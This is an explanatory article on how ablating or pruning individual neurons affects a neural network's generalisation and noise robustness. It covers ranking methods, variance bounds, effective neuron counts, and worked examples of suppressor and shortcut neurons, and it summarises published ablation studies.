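# How Removing Individual Neurons Affects a Network's Generalisation and Robustness to Noise

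## Neurons, ablation, pruning and what is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through successive layers of simple computing elements, called neurons or units. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Training does not assign specific jobs to specific neurons, so a finished network may depend on a few neurons or spread its work over thousands. To find out which, researchers silence neurons and measure how the output changes. Neuroscientists would like to do the same with brains, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that technical constraints make it hard to silence a single living cell. In an artificial network, the experimenter can read the activity of every neuron and switch off any of them.

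### What counts as a neuron

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, either the raw input or the outputs of the layer before. It multiplies each number by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function replaces negative sums with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

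With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Swapping the inputs gives −2, so the neuron outputs 0. The next layer receives the output a multiplied by a second set of weights, the outgoing weights, so a very active neuron with tiny outgoing weights has little effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) therefore describes a neuron by its activation value and its output weight vector.

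Convolutional networks, which process images, apply a small grid of weights (a filter) at every position in the image, producing a map of activations called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which set the pattern for much later work, treated each feature map as one unit, so removing a "neuron" from such a network removes one detector from every position in the image.

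In a language model, each feed-forward layer expands the vector that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) into a longer list of hidden values, then projects that list back down. The neurons are the hidden values before the downward projection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these are a better choice of unit than the coordinates of the layer's final output because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden value separately, which makes them natural units. In a search for the smallest set of elements that would reproduce a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of output coordinates.

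Most current language models also use a gated neuron, usually the variety known as SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026). It has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product h is the neuron's activation, which scales one row of the output matrix (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025). Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a negative activation. Its activations can therefore average near zero even if it responds strongly to many inputs, so a study's results can depend on whether it averages signed or absolute values.

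Some authors use the word "neuron" differently. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) study "weight-level neurons", which are single connections. Zeroing one connection is a much smaller operation than silencing a unit, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

### Ablation, pruning and added noise

Ablation fixes a neuron's output in a trained network so that it no longer depends on the input. The weights stay the same, and the network is not retrained. The experimenter must choose a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is an arbitrary value for the model. Alternatives include the neuron's mean output, its output on a different input, and the constant that does the least damage. The choice can change how important a neuron appears to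 be.

Pruning permanently removes a neuron by cutting its input and output weights. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) calls this node pruning and contrasts it with weight pruning, which deletes scattered individual connections. The aim is normally a smaller network that needs less computation. Engineers tend to prune in rounds, training the network further after each one to recover lost accuracy, as *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) describes.

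Before any retraining, pruning a neuron (removing it) and ablating it (clamping its output to zero) have the same effect on the layers that follow. The methods differ once the pruned network is retrained, because the surviving neurons can take over the lost neuron's work. Accuracy after pruning and retraining therefore shows whether a network can do without a neuron, while accuracy after ablation shows how much the network was using it. Ablating a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy even if retraining would fully restore it.

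Adding noise to a neuron is milder than replacing its value, because the noisy value still carries information about the input. Morcos and colleagues added zero-mean noise to every unit and scaled it to each unit's variance, so that it disturbed weakly and strongly varying neurons in proportion. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class added noise as a partial ablation. They define a total ablation as one in which the replacement value is statistically independent of the input.

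### Ranking neurons

To remove the "top" or "bottom" neurons, an experimenter must first put them in order, and there are several ways to do it.

Mean activity is a neuron's average response over a stated dataset. A related measure, common in pruning, is the percentage of inputs on which a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero.

The size of the outgoing weights is a ranking that needs no data at all. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, take the length of each neuron's outgoing weight vector, on the ground that at a given activation a neuron with small outgoing weights can hardly affect the output, whatever it computes. (From the same lengths they derive an effective neuron count, an estimate of how many neurons share the work.)

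Class selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to its preferred class than to the others. Let M be its mean response to the class that excites it most, and R its mean response to all the other classes:

selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

A neuron that averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else has a class selectivity index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the neuron has the same average response to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues adapted the index from neuroscience and acknowledge that it measures information imperfectly, because a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The 0-to-1 range also depends on activations never being negative, which is true for ReLU but not for gated neurons.

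Gradient-based scores estimate the effect of removing a neuron without actually removing it. The derivative ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the network's loss L, its measure of error, changes as the neuron's output a changes. Multiplying it by a gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if a went to zero, and the score is the average size of a × ∂L/∂a over many inputs. One backward pass scores every neuron. Li and Janson object that a gradient describes the loss only near the neuron's current output, and in a highly nonlinear network the loss may change quite differently as that output goes to zero.

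A neuron's importance is the drop in the network's performance when that neuron is ablated. Measuring it takes one test run per neuron. The result depends on which kind of performance is tested, such as overall accuracy, accuracy on one class or accuracy on noisy images. It also depends on which other neurons are present. If two neurons are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, and both will then look unimportant unless they are removed together.

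A made-up network with four neurons shows how far the rankings can diverge. It classifies ten pictures, five of cats and five of dogs, by multiplying each neuron's activity by its outgoing weight and adding the results. A positive total means "cat".

- Neuron A has activity 6 on every picture and a weight of +0.2.
- Neuron B has a weight of +3, but is active only on one unusual cat (1.0) and one dog (0.5).
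- Neuron C has activity 2.5 on the four ordinary cats, none on the other pictures, and a weight of +0.8.
- Neuron D has a weight of −1. Its activity is 3 on every dog, 1 on two of the ordinary cats, 1.5 on the other two and 2 on the unusual one.

The intact network gets all ten pictures right. The gradient score here uses the total instead of the loss. A neuron's importance is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when its output is set to zero.

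| Neuron | Mean activity | Size of outgoing weight | Class selectivity | Gradient score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 10 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20 |
| D | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 50 |

Neuron A is the most active but is dispensable. B has by far the largest weight but is needed for only one picture. D is the most important neuron, because without it the network classifies every dog as a cat, yet it ranks second by activity, weight and selectivity. Removing the "middle-ranked neurons" on any of those three rankings would therefore remove the most important one. The middle pair is A and C when ranked by gradient, and B and C when ranked by measured importance, so "middle-ranked" is meaningful only when the ranking is named.

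Trained networks show the same disagreement. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) zeroed each neuron in three hidden layers of small digit classifiers and compared the accuracy lost with the usual scores. The rank correlations (1 means identical order, 0 no relation) in the three layers were +0.24, −0.20 and +0.29 for mean activity, +0.12, +0.57 and +0.28 for outgoing weights, and +0.21, +0.20 and +0.30 for the gradient score. These figures are a poor guide to large networks because each layer had only five neurons, most of which were active on almost every input. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) found better agreement in a 32-layer image classifier, with correlations of about 0.43 to 0.44 for both weight-based and gradient-based scores, but reports that such correlations can fall sharply when scores are normalised differently across layers. For single connections,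 Chen and colleagues found that at most about 25% of the largest tenth by weight were also in the tenth that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance.

Careful studies rank neurons in more than one way. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) ranks neurons by how closely their activity tracks location and inactivates them in successive blocks of eight, from the top down. It also separately removes neurons in order of a displacement score.

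### What the experiments measure

An ablation curve plots a network's accuracy against the share of neurons removed. It starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance level. The area under the curve summarises tolerance of neuron loss in one number, which depends on the order of removal and the data used to measure accuracy. Sager and colleagues compute the area both for random deletion and for deletion starting with the neurons that have the largest outgoing weights. Morcos and colleagues drew many of their curves using accuracy on the training examples, because some of their networks had learned random labels and could not generalise at all. Such curves show how well a network retains what it has fitted, not how well it handles new cases.

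Generalisation in the ordinary sense is accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set that the network did not train on. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another hospital or sketches instead of photographs. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for such shifts, measures the damage from a shift as the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, and finds that a fair in-distribution comparison has to be chosen case by case.

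Robustness to noise covers two kinds of test that are easily confused. Corruption tests degrade the inputs without regard to the network, using random pixel noise, blur or a change of contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, standardised this kind of test for images. Adversarial attacks use the network itself to choose the change, for instance by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, call these average-case and worst-case robustness. In their experiments, a change that improved one made the other worse, so a study that reports only one does not establish the other. *Useful nonrobust features are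 ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests the same medical-image classifiers separately on familiar data, on corrupted copies and under a strong attack.

The noise gap is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on the same inputs with noise, and it can mislead after an ablation. Suppose an intact network scores 95% on clean images and 80% on noisy ones, a gap of 15 points, and ablation lowers the scores to 60% and 50%. The gap shrinks to 10 points because the network has less accuracy to lose, even though it now does far worse on noisy images. Leavitt and Morcos guard against this by also dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. In the example, that ratio barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.83. It is safest to report both accuracies.

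Forgetting is a loss of performance on something the network had already learned. Ablation may cause it directly, as when a network that classified 98% of its training images correctly classifies only 70% correctly after some neurons are removed. Further training may also cause it, as when learning a second task makes the network worse at the first. A network can forget without generalising worse, since it might misclassify some training examples it had memorised individually and still perform as well as before on new ones.

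"Noise" can mean random changes to the activity of neurons inside the network, random changes to the input data, or wrong labels in the training set. The noise gap concerns only the input data. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) combines the first two, training image classifiers with noise in an internal layer and testing them on manipulated images. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise, and later added noise to its neurons. They did not add noise to the images, so their finding that memorising networks are more fragile does not show how well such networks classify noisy images.

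## Theory: what removing a neuron should do

Some effects of removing a neuron follow from arithmetic alone. If a neuron's output barely varies over a dataset, replacing it with a constant changes the network's output on that dataset only slightly. The size of the change depends on how much the neuron's output varies and on the weights that come after it.

### The variance bound

Take a neuron whose activation a has mean μ and standard deviation σ over some dataset, and fix its output at μ. On any one input, the signal to the next layer changes by (μ − a) × w, where w is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights. Passing through a ReLU can shrink that change but never enlarge it. Passing through a weight matrix can enlarge it by at most a fixed factor, the matrix's operator norm. If the remaining matrices have operator norms M₁, M₂ and so on, the output moves by at most |a − μ| × ‖w‖ × M₁ ×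 M₂ × …, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Taking the root mean square over the dataset turns |a − μ| into σ:

root-mean-square change in output ≤ K × σ, where K = ‖w‖ × M₁ × M₂ × …

A neuron with σ = 0 has the same activation for every input in the dataset, so it acts as a bias. Deleting it and adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases leaves the network's outputs on that dataset unchanged.

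Replacing a neuron's output a with a constant c gives an expected squared error of σ² + (μ − c)², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a, so the best constant is the mean. Setting the output to zero adds μ² to the error, and μ² can be far larger than σ². *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) removed the half of the feed-forward neurons with the lowest variance from DeiT-Base, an image classifier that is 81.7% accurate when intact. Before any retraining, accuracy was 66.4% when the removed neurons' mean outputs were kept and 26.0% when they were discarded.

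Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case in the language model LLaMA2-7B. Up to four values in its hidden state, the running vector that each layer adds to, are enormous and nearly constant. These values are not neurons in the sense used here. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69.0% to 36.8%, while setting them to their means lowered it by 0.01 of a percentage point. The case also shows how loose the bound can be. The largest value averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which is hundreds of times that of an ordinary value beside it, so a ranking by variance would put it among the last to remove. The model rescales its hidden state before each later computation, which probably explains why a standard deviation of 5.5% of the mean matters so little.

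Ranking neurons by σ alone differs from ranking them by the bound, because K includes each neuron's outgoing weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles σ without changing what the network computes. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that when the output is a linear function of the neuron, the mean squared error from fixing the neuron at its mean is exactly σ²‖w‖², which this rescaling does not change. Asiaee rescaled the neurons of two image classifiers by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and kept the top half by each score. The score σ²‖w‖² picked the same neurons every time. The overlap between the sets picked by variance fell to about 0.35 for one classifier and 0.37 for the other, roughly what two random halves would give.

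A small change in output can cause a large change in accuracy. A prediction can flip only if the leading class was ahead by a small margin or the scores moved a long way. Asiaee shows that, for any threshold ε, the share of predictions that change is at most the share with a margin of 2ε or less, plus D/ε², where D is the mean squared change in the scores. With a root-mean-square change of 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the second term is 0.01/0.25, or 4%, while the first depends on the inputs. If noise leaves many inputs close to a decision boundary, removing a neuron can lower accuracy more, even if it moves the scores no more than it does on clean inputs.

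The bound also weakens with depth and with the number of neurons removed. If σ is 0.01, ‖w‖ is 1 and five later matrices each have an operator norm of 3, the bound is 0.01 × 3⁵ = 2.43. A change that large would be enough to overturn many predictions, but the true change may be tiny. When several neurons are removed at once, the total error equals the sum of the individual errors only if the neurons do not interact. Asiaee found that interaction terms made up about 85% of the size of the matrix describing the loss's curvature in blocks of 32 neurons from the last hidden layer of a small image classifier.

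### When a quiet neuron becomes active

Both μ and σ describe a neuron on one dataset, so the guarantee no longer applies when the data change. Suppose a neuron responds with activation 5 to snow and 0 to everything else, and 1 training image in 10,000 contains snow. Its mean is 0.0005 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so replacing it with its mean causes little error on the training set. On a winter test set where 30% of images contain snow, the same replacement gives a root-mean-square error of 2.74 in the neuron's output, about 55 times larger. The weights after the neuron are unchanged, so the bound on the output error grows by the same factor.

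In language models, a neuron's measured importance can change considerably with the text used to measure it. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked feed-forward neurons by an importance score computed from their activations. The median rank correlation was 0.98 between two samples of the same text source and 0.62 between Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection drawn largely from newspapers. Some neurons kept almost the same rank while others changed rank substantially, so a neuron's stability across datasets is worth measuring separately.

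Changing the task has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers pruned neurons from a model that both interprets and generates images. The model scored 79.2 on a test of image understanding when they chose the neurons using examples of understanding tasks, and 74.8 when they used examples of image generation. Some neurons that looked dispensable for generating images mattered for interpreting them.

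A bound can avoid this weakness by ignoring the data. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) bounds the output error from crashed neurons using the number that fail, the weights, the depth of the layer and the steepness of the activation function. Such a bound holds for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it must allow for the worst possible input, so it can't be used to identify a neuron that is harmless in practice.

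### Random deletion and the effective neuron count

If neurons disappear at random, the damage depends on how evenly they share the work. Sager and colleagues derive this for a score that is a sum of non-negative contributions, y = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. Delete each neuron independently with probability p. Neuron i then contributes aᵢ with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which has mean (1 − p)aᵢ and variance p(1 − p)aᵢ². Because the deletions are independent, the variances add:

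mean of surviving score = (1 − p) Σaᵢ

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) Σaᵢ²)

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative fluctuation:

relative fluctuation = √(p / ((1 − p)N)), where N = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

N is the effective neuron count. Four neurons contributing 5 each have N = 400/100 = 4. Four neurons contributing 17, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total but N = 400/292 = 1.37, because one neuron contributes 85% of the total.

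Two networks that Sager and colleagues trained on modular addition have effective counts of 154 and 254 in a layer of 256 neurons. At p = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/√N, so the score fluctuates by 8.1% in the first network and 6.3% in the second. At p = 0.8 it fluctuates twice as much, by 16.1% and 12.5%. Removal also lowers the average score, by half at p = 0.5, but the largest class score stays the largest if all of them shrink by the same proportion. Errors come from the fluctuation, which can push one class's score below another's.

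These percentages are illustrative because the counts of 154 and 254 come from the lengths of outgoing weights, not from the contributions in the formula. When Sager and colleagues computed the counts from the measured effect of removing each neuron, they got about 108 and 205, which would give fluctuations of 9.6% and 7.0%.

The fluctuation also depends on how neurons are chosen for removal. Many experiments remove an exact share of the neurons instead of tossing a coin for each one. If all neurons contribute equally, removing exactly half always leaves exactly half the score, so there is no fluctuation. For a layer of 256 neurons, the formula for exact shares gives a fluctuation of 5.1% at N = 154 and 0.6% at N = 254, a much wider gap than coin-tossing produces.

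Negative contributions can lower N even more. Suppose 55 neurons contribute +1 and 45 contribute −1. The score is 10, the sum of squares is 100, and N = 10²/100 = 1. Deleting half the neurons at random then gives a fluctuation as large as the average surviving score, even though all 100 contributions are the same size. A count based on the lengths of outgoing weights would be 100, because it ignores sign.

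The effective count N also determines how much noise inside the network affects the total. If each contribution varies independently by a fraction s of its size, the total varies by a fraction s/√N of its size, so spreading the work across more neurons reduces the effect of the noise. Noise in the input, however, reaches many neurons at once. If it changes every contribution by the same fraction s, the total also changes by s, however many neurons there are. Tolerance of random deletion therefore does not imply tolerance of noisy inputs, which depends on how the neurons' errors are correlated.

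### A neuron that cancels noise

A network with two neurons can illustrate the effect of removing one. The correct label y is +1 or −1, with both equally common. Neuron A outputs y + e₁ and neuron B outputs e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are noise. The network predicts the sign of A − B.

On clean data, e₁ and e₂ are zero, so B has no activity, no variance and a gradient score of zero, and removing it doesn't change the output. Now suppose both noises follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If e₁ and e₂ are the same, B subtracts A's noise exactly and the network makes no errors. Without B, the output is y + e₁, which has the wrong sign when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to y. This happens 15.9% of the time. If e₁ and e₂ are independent, B adds a second source of noise. The combined noise has a standard deviation of √2, which gives an error rate of 24.0%. Removing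 B lowers the error rate to 15.9%.

| Input | Error with B | Error without B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy, e₁ = e₂ | 0% | 15.9% |
| Noisy, e₁ and e₂ independent | 24.0% | 15.9% |

Between these extremes, the effect of B depends on the correlation r between e₁ and e₂. The noise in A − B has variance 2 − 2r, compared with 1 when B is removed, so B reduces the noise if r is above 0.5 and increases it if r is below 0.5. A change in lighting that affects both neurons alike would give a high correlation, while independent noise on separate groups of pixels would give a correlation near zero. The same ablation could therefore make a network worse on one kind of corrupted image and better on another.

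The example adapts a standard one from research on explaining models' decisions. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses one input that is the label plus noise and another that is the noise alone, with weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call the noise-only input a suppressor, meaning an input that improves predictions without being predictive itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical case. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading.

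The size of a suppressor's weight is a poor guide to what it contributes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that weights of 1 and −1 make two inputs look equally important, although only one carries any signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general version, in which the weight needed for exact cancellation also depends on how strongly the suppressor picks up the noise. If B recorded the noise at half strength, its weight would have to be −2, and a ranking by size of outgoing weight would place it above A.

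In those published versions the noise is always present, whereas here B is inactive on clean data. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activity, so the network could learn to give B a weight of −1 only by training on noisy data. With clean data alone, B's weight would stay at its random starting value, perhaps shrunk by regularisation, and would help against noise only by luck.

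### A neuron that reads a shortcut

A very active neuron can be just as misleading. Suppose neuron S responds to a cue such as the background of a photograph, which indicates the right class 95% of the time in training and 50% elsewhere. Neuron F responds to the object itself and is right 90% of the time everywhere. S contributes +3 or −3 to the output and F contributes +1 or −1, so S always determines the sign of the total.

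| Network | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 50% |
| Without S | 90% | 90% |
| Without F | 95% | 50% |

S is the more active neuron on familiar data and also the more important one, with an importance of 5 points. But removing it raises accuracy on shifted data by 40 points. F has an importance of zero on both datasets because S always outweighs it, yet F makes 90% accuracy possible on shifted data.

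Ordinary training would favour S. If the two neurons make their errors independently, the best contributions for predicting the training labels are the log odds that each is right, which are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for S and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for F. With only two neurons, the larger contribution always determines the prediction, so F never changes it. Measuring importance by loss instead of accuracy would at least show that F has an effect, because the network is more confident when F agrees with S than when it disagrees.

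The gain from removing S depends on the rest of the network. If we add a second neuron like F, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others, and give all three their log-odds contributions, any two neurons that agree outweigh the third. The intact network scores 98.1% on familiar data and 90% on shifted data. Without S, it scores 90% on both if a coin toss settles ties. Removing the shortcut now lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on familiar data and doesn't change it on shifted data, because the two reliable neurons could already outweigh S.

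A neuron's activity and importance on clean, familiar data therefore do not determine its role under noise or distribution shift. A neuron that cancels noise can have zero activity and importance on clean data, and one that scores high on both can cause errors on other data. Predicting the effect of removing a neuron requires knowing how its errors relate to those of the remaining neurons on the data being tested.

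### What the examples leave out

The examples add up contributions, but real networks are nonlinear, and one neuron can change how others respond. For example, a ReLU might receive a constant 10 from one neuron and a signal x from another. As long as x stays above −10, the output is 10 + x, which preserves the signal. Setting the constant to zero changes the output to max(0, x), which discards all negative values of x. The first neuron carried no information about the input, but it kept the ReLU away from its threshold. Replacing the neuron's output with its mean would have preserved this effect.

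Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that very large hidden-state values make neurons throughout a network less likely to cross their thresholds when the input changes slightly. They tested the idea on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Under an adversarial attack, 59.4% of the intact model's predictions stayed the same, compared with 57.3% after they zeroed four random values and 2.0% after they zeroed the four largest. Zeroing the largest values also reduced accuracy without an attack from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the fragility may reflect general damage to the model. The experiment did not test replacing values with their mean or disturbing the input with random noise.

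The examples also omit depth. Every contribution in them reaches the output directly, whereas in a deep network later layers can amplify an error, cancel it or block it at a threshold. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound on output error for multilayer networks whose neurons crash at random. The derivation assumes that failures are rare and that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave alike, so the bound suits light damage better than the deletion of half a layer.

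The examples also assume that each neuron represents a single feature. Many networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, so neurons have to share features. The difficulty arises even with two features and two neurons. Let s and f be the shortcut and the reliable cue, each +1 or −1, and let neuron P output s + f and neuron Q output s − f. The network computes 2P + Q = 3s + f, the same function as in the shortcut example, so its accuracy is again 95% on familiar data and 50% on shifted data. If ties are broken at random, removing Q changes these to 92.5% and 70%, while removing P changes them to 52.5% and 30%. Removing S in the earlier example gave 90% on both datasets, but neither removal does so here because the shortcut is spread across both neurons.

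## Comparing networks: neuron reliance, generalisation and noise

Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well and still differ in how they handle new ones. Morcos and colleagues asked whether such networks also differ in how much they depend on individual neurons. They expected a difference because a network that memorises labels must store something about each example, which takes more capacity than storing the pattern behind the labels. With more of the network in use, a random disturbance is more likely to hit something it needs. This argument assumes that memorising fills a sizeable part of the network. A very large network could memorise everything and still have room for spare copies.

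### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues tested the idea on three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained several copies of each network with different fractions of the training labels shuffled, so that some copies had to memorise more than others.

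They then silenced neurons in ten different random orders and recorded training accuracy as the number of silenced neurons grew. In the digit classifier they removed neurons from every layer, and in the two larger networks they removed feature maps from the last three layers. They set each removed neuron to zero because setting it to its mean output did more damage, contrary to the variance argument. Every curve began near 100% because every network had fitted its training set. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after considerably fewer removals, although a network with more shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than one with fewer. Adding noise to all neurons at once gave the same result in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so the fragility is not limited to deleting neurons one by one.

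To see whether the same pattern appears without forced memorisation, the team trained 200 copies of one CIFAR-10 network on the correct labels. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), which the team varied to get a wide spread of generalisation. The five copies that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a smaller area under the ablation curve tended to have a larger generalisation error, but they fell into separate clusters instead of along a smooth line. The relationship also held within clusters, so differences between clusters do not fully explain it. The learning rate might explain it, because if some learning rates make networks both fragile and poor at generalising, the two will go together even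 if neither causes the other.

The strongest correlation comes from a second set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914. Morcos and colleagues then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. It had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, and was among the top five in 83% and the top ten in 98%. Random choice would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was one percentage point below that of the best available setting.

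Computing the area requires no held-out data, so it could help someone who has too few labelled examples to set any aside. It might also show when to stop training. In a digit classifier, the area began to shrink when the test loss started to diverge from the training loss. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728.

The area under a curve depends on where the curve starts and how fast it falls. A setting that trains networks badly gives low training accuracy, a small area and low test accuracy, even if the networks are no more fragile than any others. Some of the 0.914 may therefore reflect how well the networks trained, unless all of them had fitted their training sets.

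The 0.914 figure concerns accuracy on noise-free data from the same distribution as the training data. Morcos and colleagues added noise to neurons but not to images, and left tests on data from a different distribution for future research.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout is a training method that silences a random share of neurons at every step. Morcos and colleagues argued that it need only protect a network against losing up to that share of its neurons. A network with spare capacity can memorise an answer and store it in several places. If it stores three copies and the dropout rate is 30%, all three vanish only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so training puts little pressure on the network to make a fourth. If an experimenter later removes 80% of the neurons, all three vanish 51% of the time.

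They tested this on digit classifiers trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Whether trained on correct or fully shuffled labels, the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the dropout rate. Soon after, the networks trained on shuffled labels began to fail. Those trained on correct labels tolerated the removal of many more neurons, and about the same number at all three dropout rates.

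Batch normalisation had a more general effect. It rescales the signals entering a layer so that each neuron's signal has a standard mean and variance over each batch of training examples. The network can then adjust both with learned parameters. CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation withstood ablation substantially better than networks trained without it. Their neurons were also less class-selective, yet each carried more information about the class. These findings are compatible because a neuron can respond to several classes and still distinguish them. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 for cats, 2 for dogs and 3 for horses has a low selectivity index of 0.33 but identifies all three classes.

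El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020), in *AL2*, measured the same kind of area in digit classifiers trained with 75% wrong labels. They silenced growing shares of the last layer before the classifying layers. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the results were:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Area under ablation curve (%) | Area ÷ test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 84.2 | 35.4 | 0.42 |
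| Batch normalisation | 74.7 | 35.1 | 0.47 |
| Dropout | 96.1 | 81.7 | 0.85 |

Batch normalisation made no difference to the area under the curve, but the network that used it started from a lower accuracy and kept a slightly larger share of it, so the result weakly supports what Morcos and colleagues found. The last column is based on the assumption that the curves start near test accuracy, because scoring the network against mostly wrong labels could not give an area of 81.7%. The large value for dropout is hard to interpret, because at that stage the dropout network had memorised far less than the other two.

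The dropout network's later training offers some support for using ablation as an early warning. Between epochs 100 and 300, its test accuracy hardly moved, from 96.1% to 95.9%, while its area fell from 81.7% to 76.2%. By epoch 700, its test accuracy had dropped to 55.4%. El Helou and colleagues also trained a dropout network with an added penalty on large activations. At epoch 300, this network had slightly lower test accuracy (95.0%) but a larger area (78.8%), and at epoch 700 its test accuracy was still 91.7%. This is only one pair of networks on one easy task, but the network with the larger area at epoch 300 lost far less accuracy afterwards.

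### Selective neurons and the "bed" unit

If batch normalisation makes neurons less selective and networks less fragile, highly selective neurons might be of little use. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each neuron's class selectivity. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit classifier. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were no more important than others. Ranking neurons by the amount of class information they carried gave similar results.

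Depth explains some of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Selectivity rises from early layers to late ones, and ablations in early layers did more damage, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When the team examined layers separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed none. They concluded that explaining a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

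Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit, a feature map in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

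Both findings hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Places has 200 validation images per class, or 73,000 in all. A 23-point drop on youth hostels means 46 more errors, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Bedrooms add 30 errors, bringing the total drop to 0.10 points. The full 0.2-point drop is about 146 images, and small gains in some classes offset part of the losses in others.

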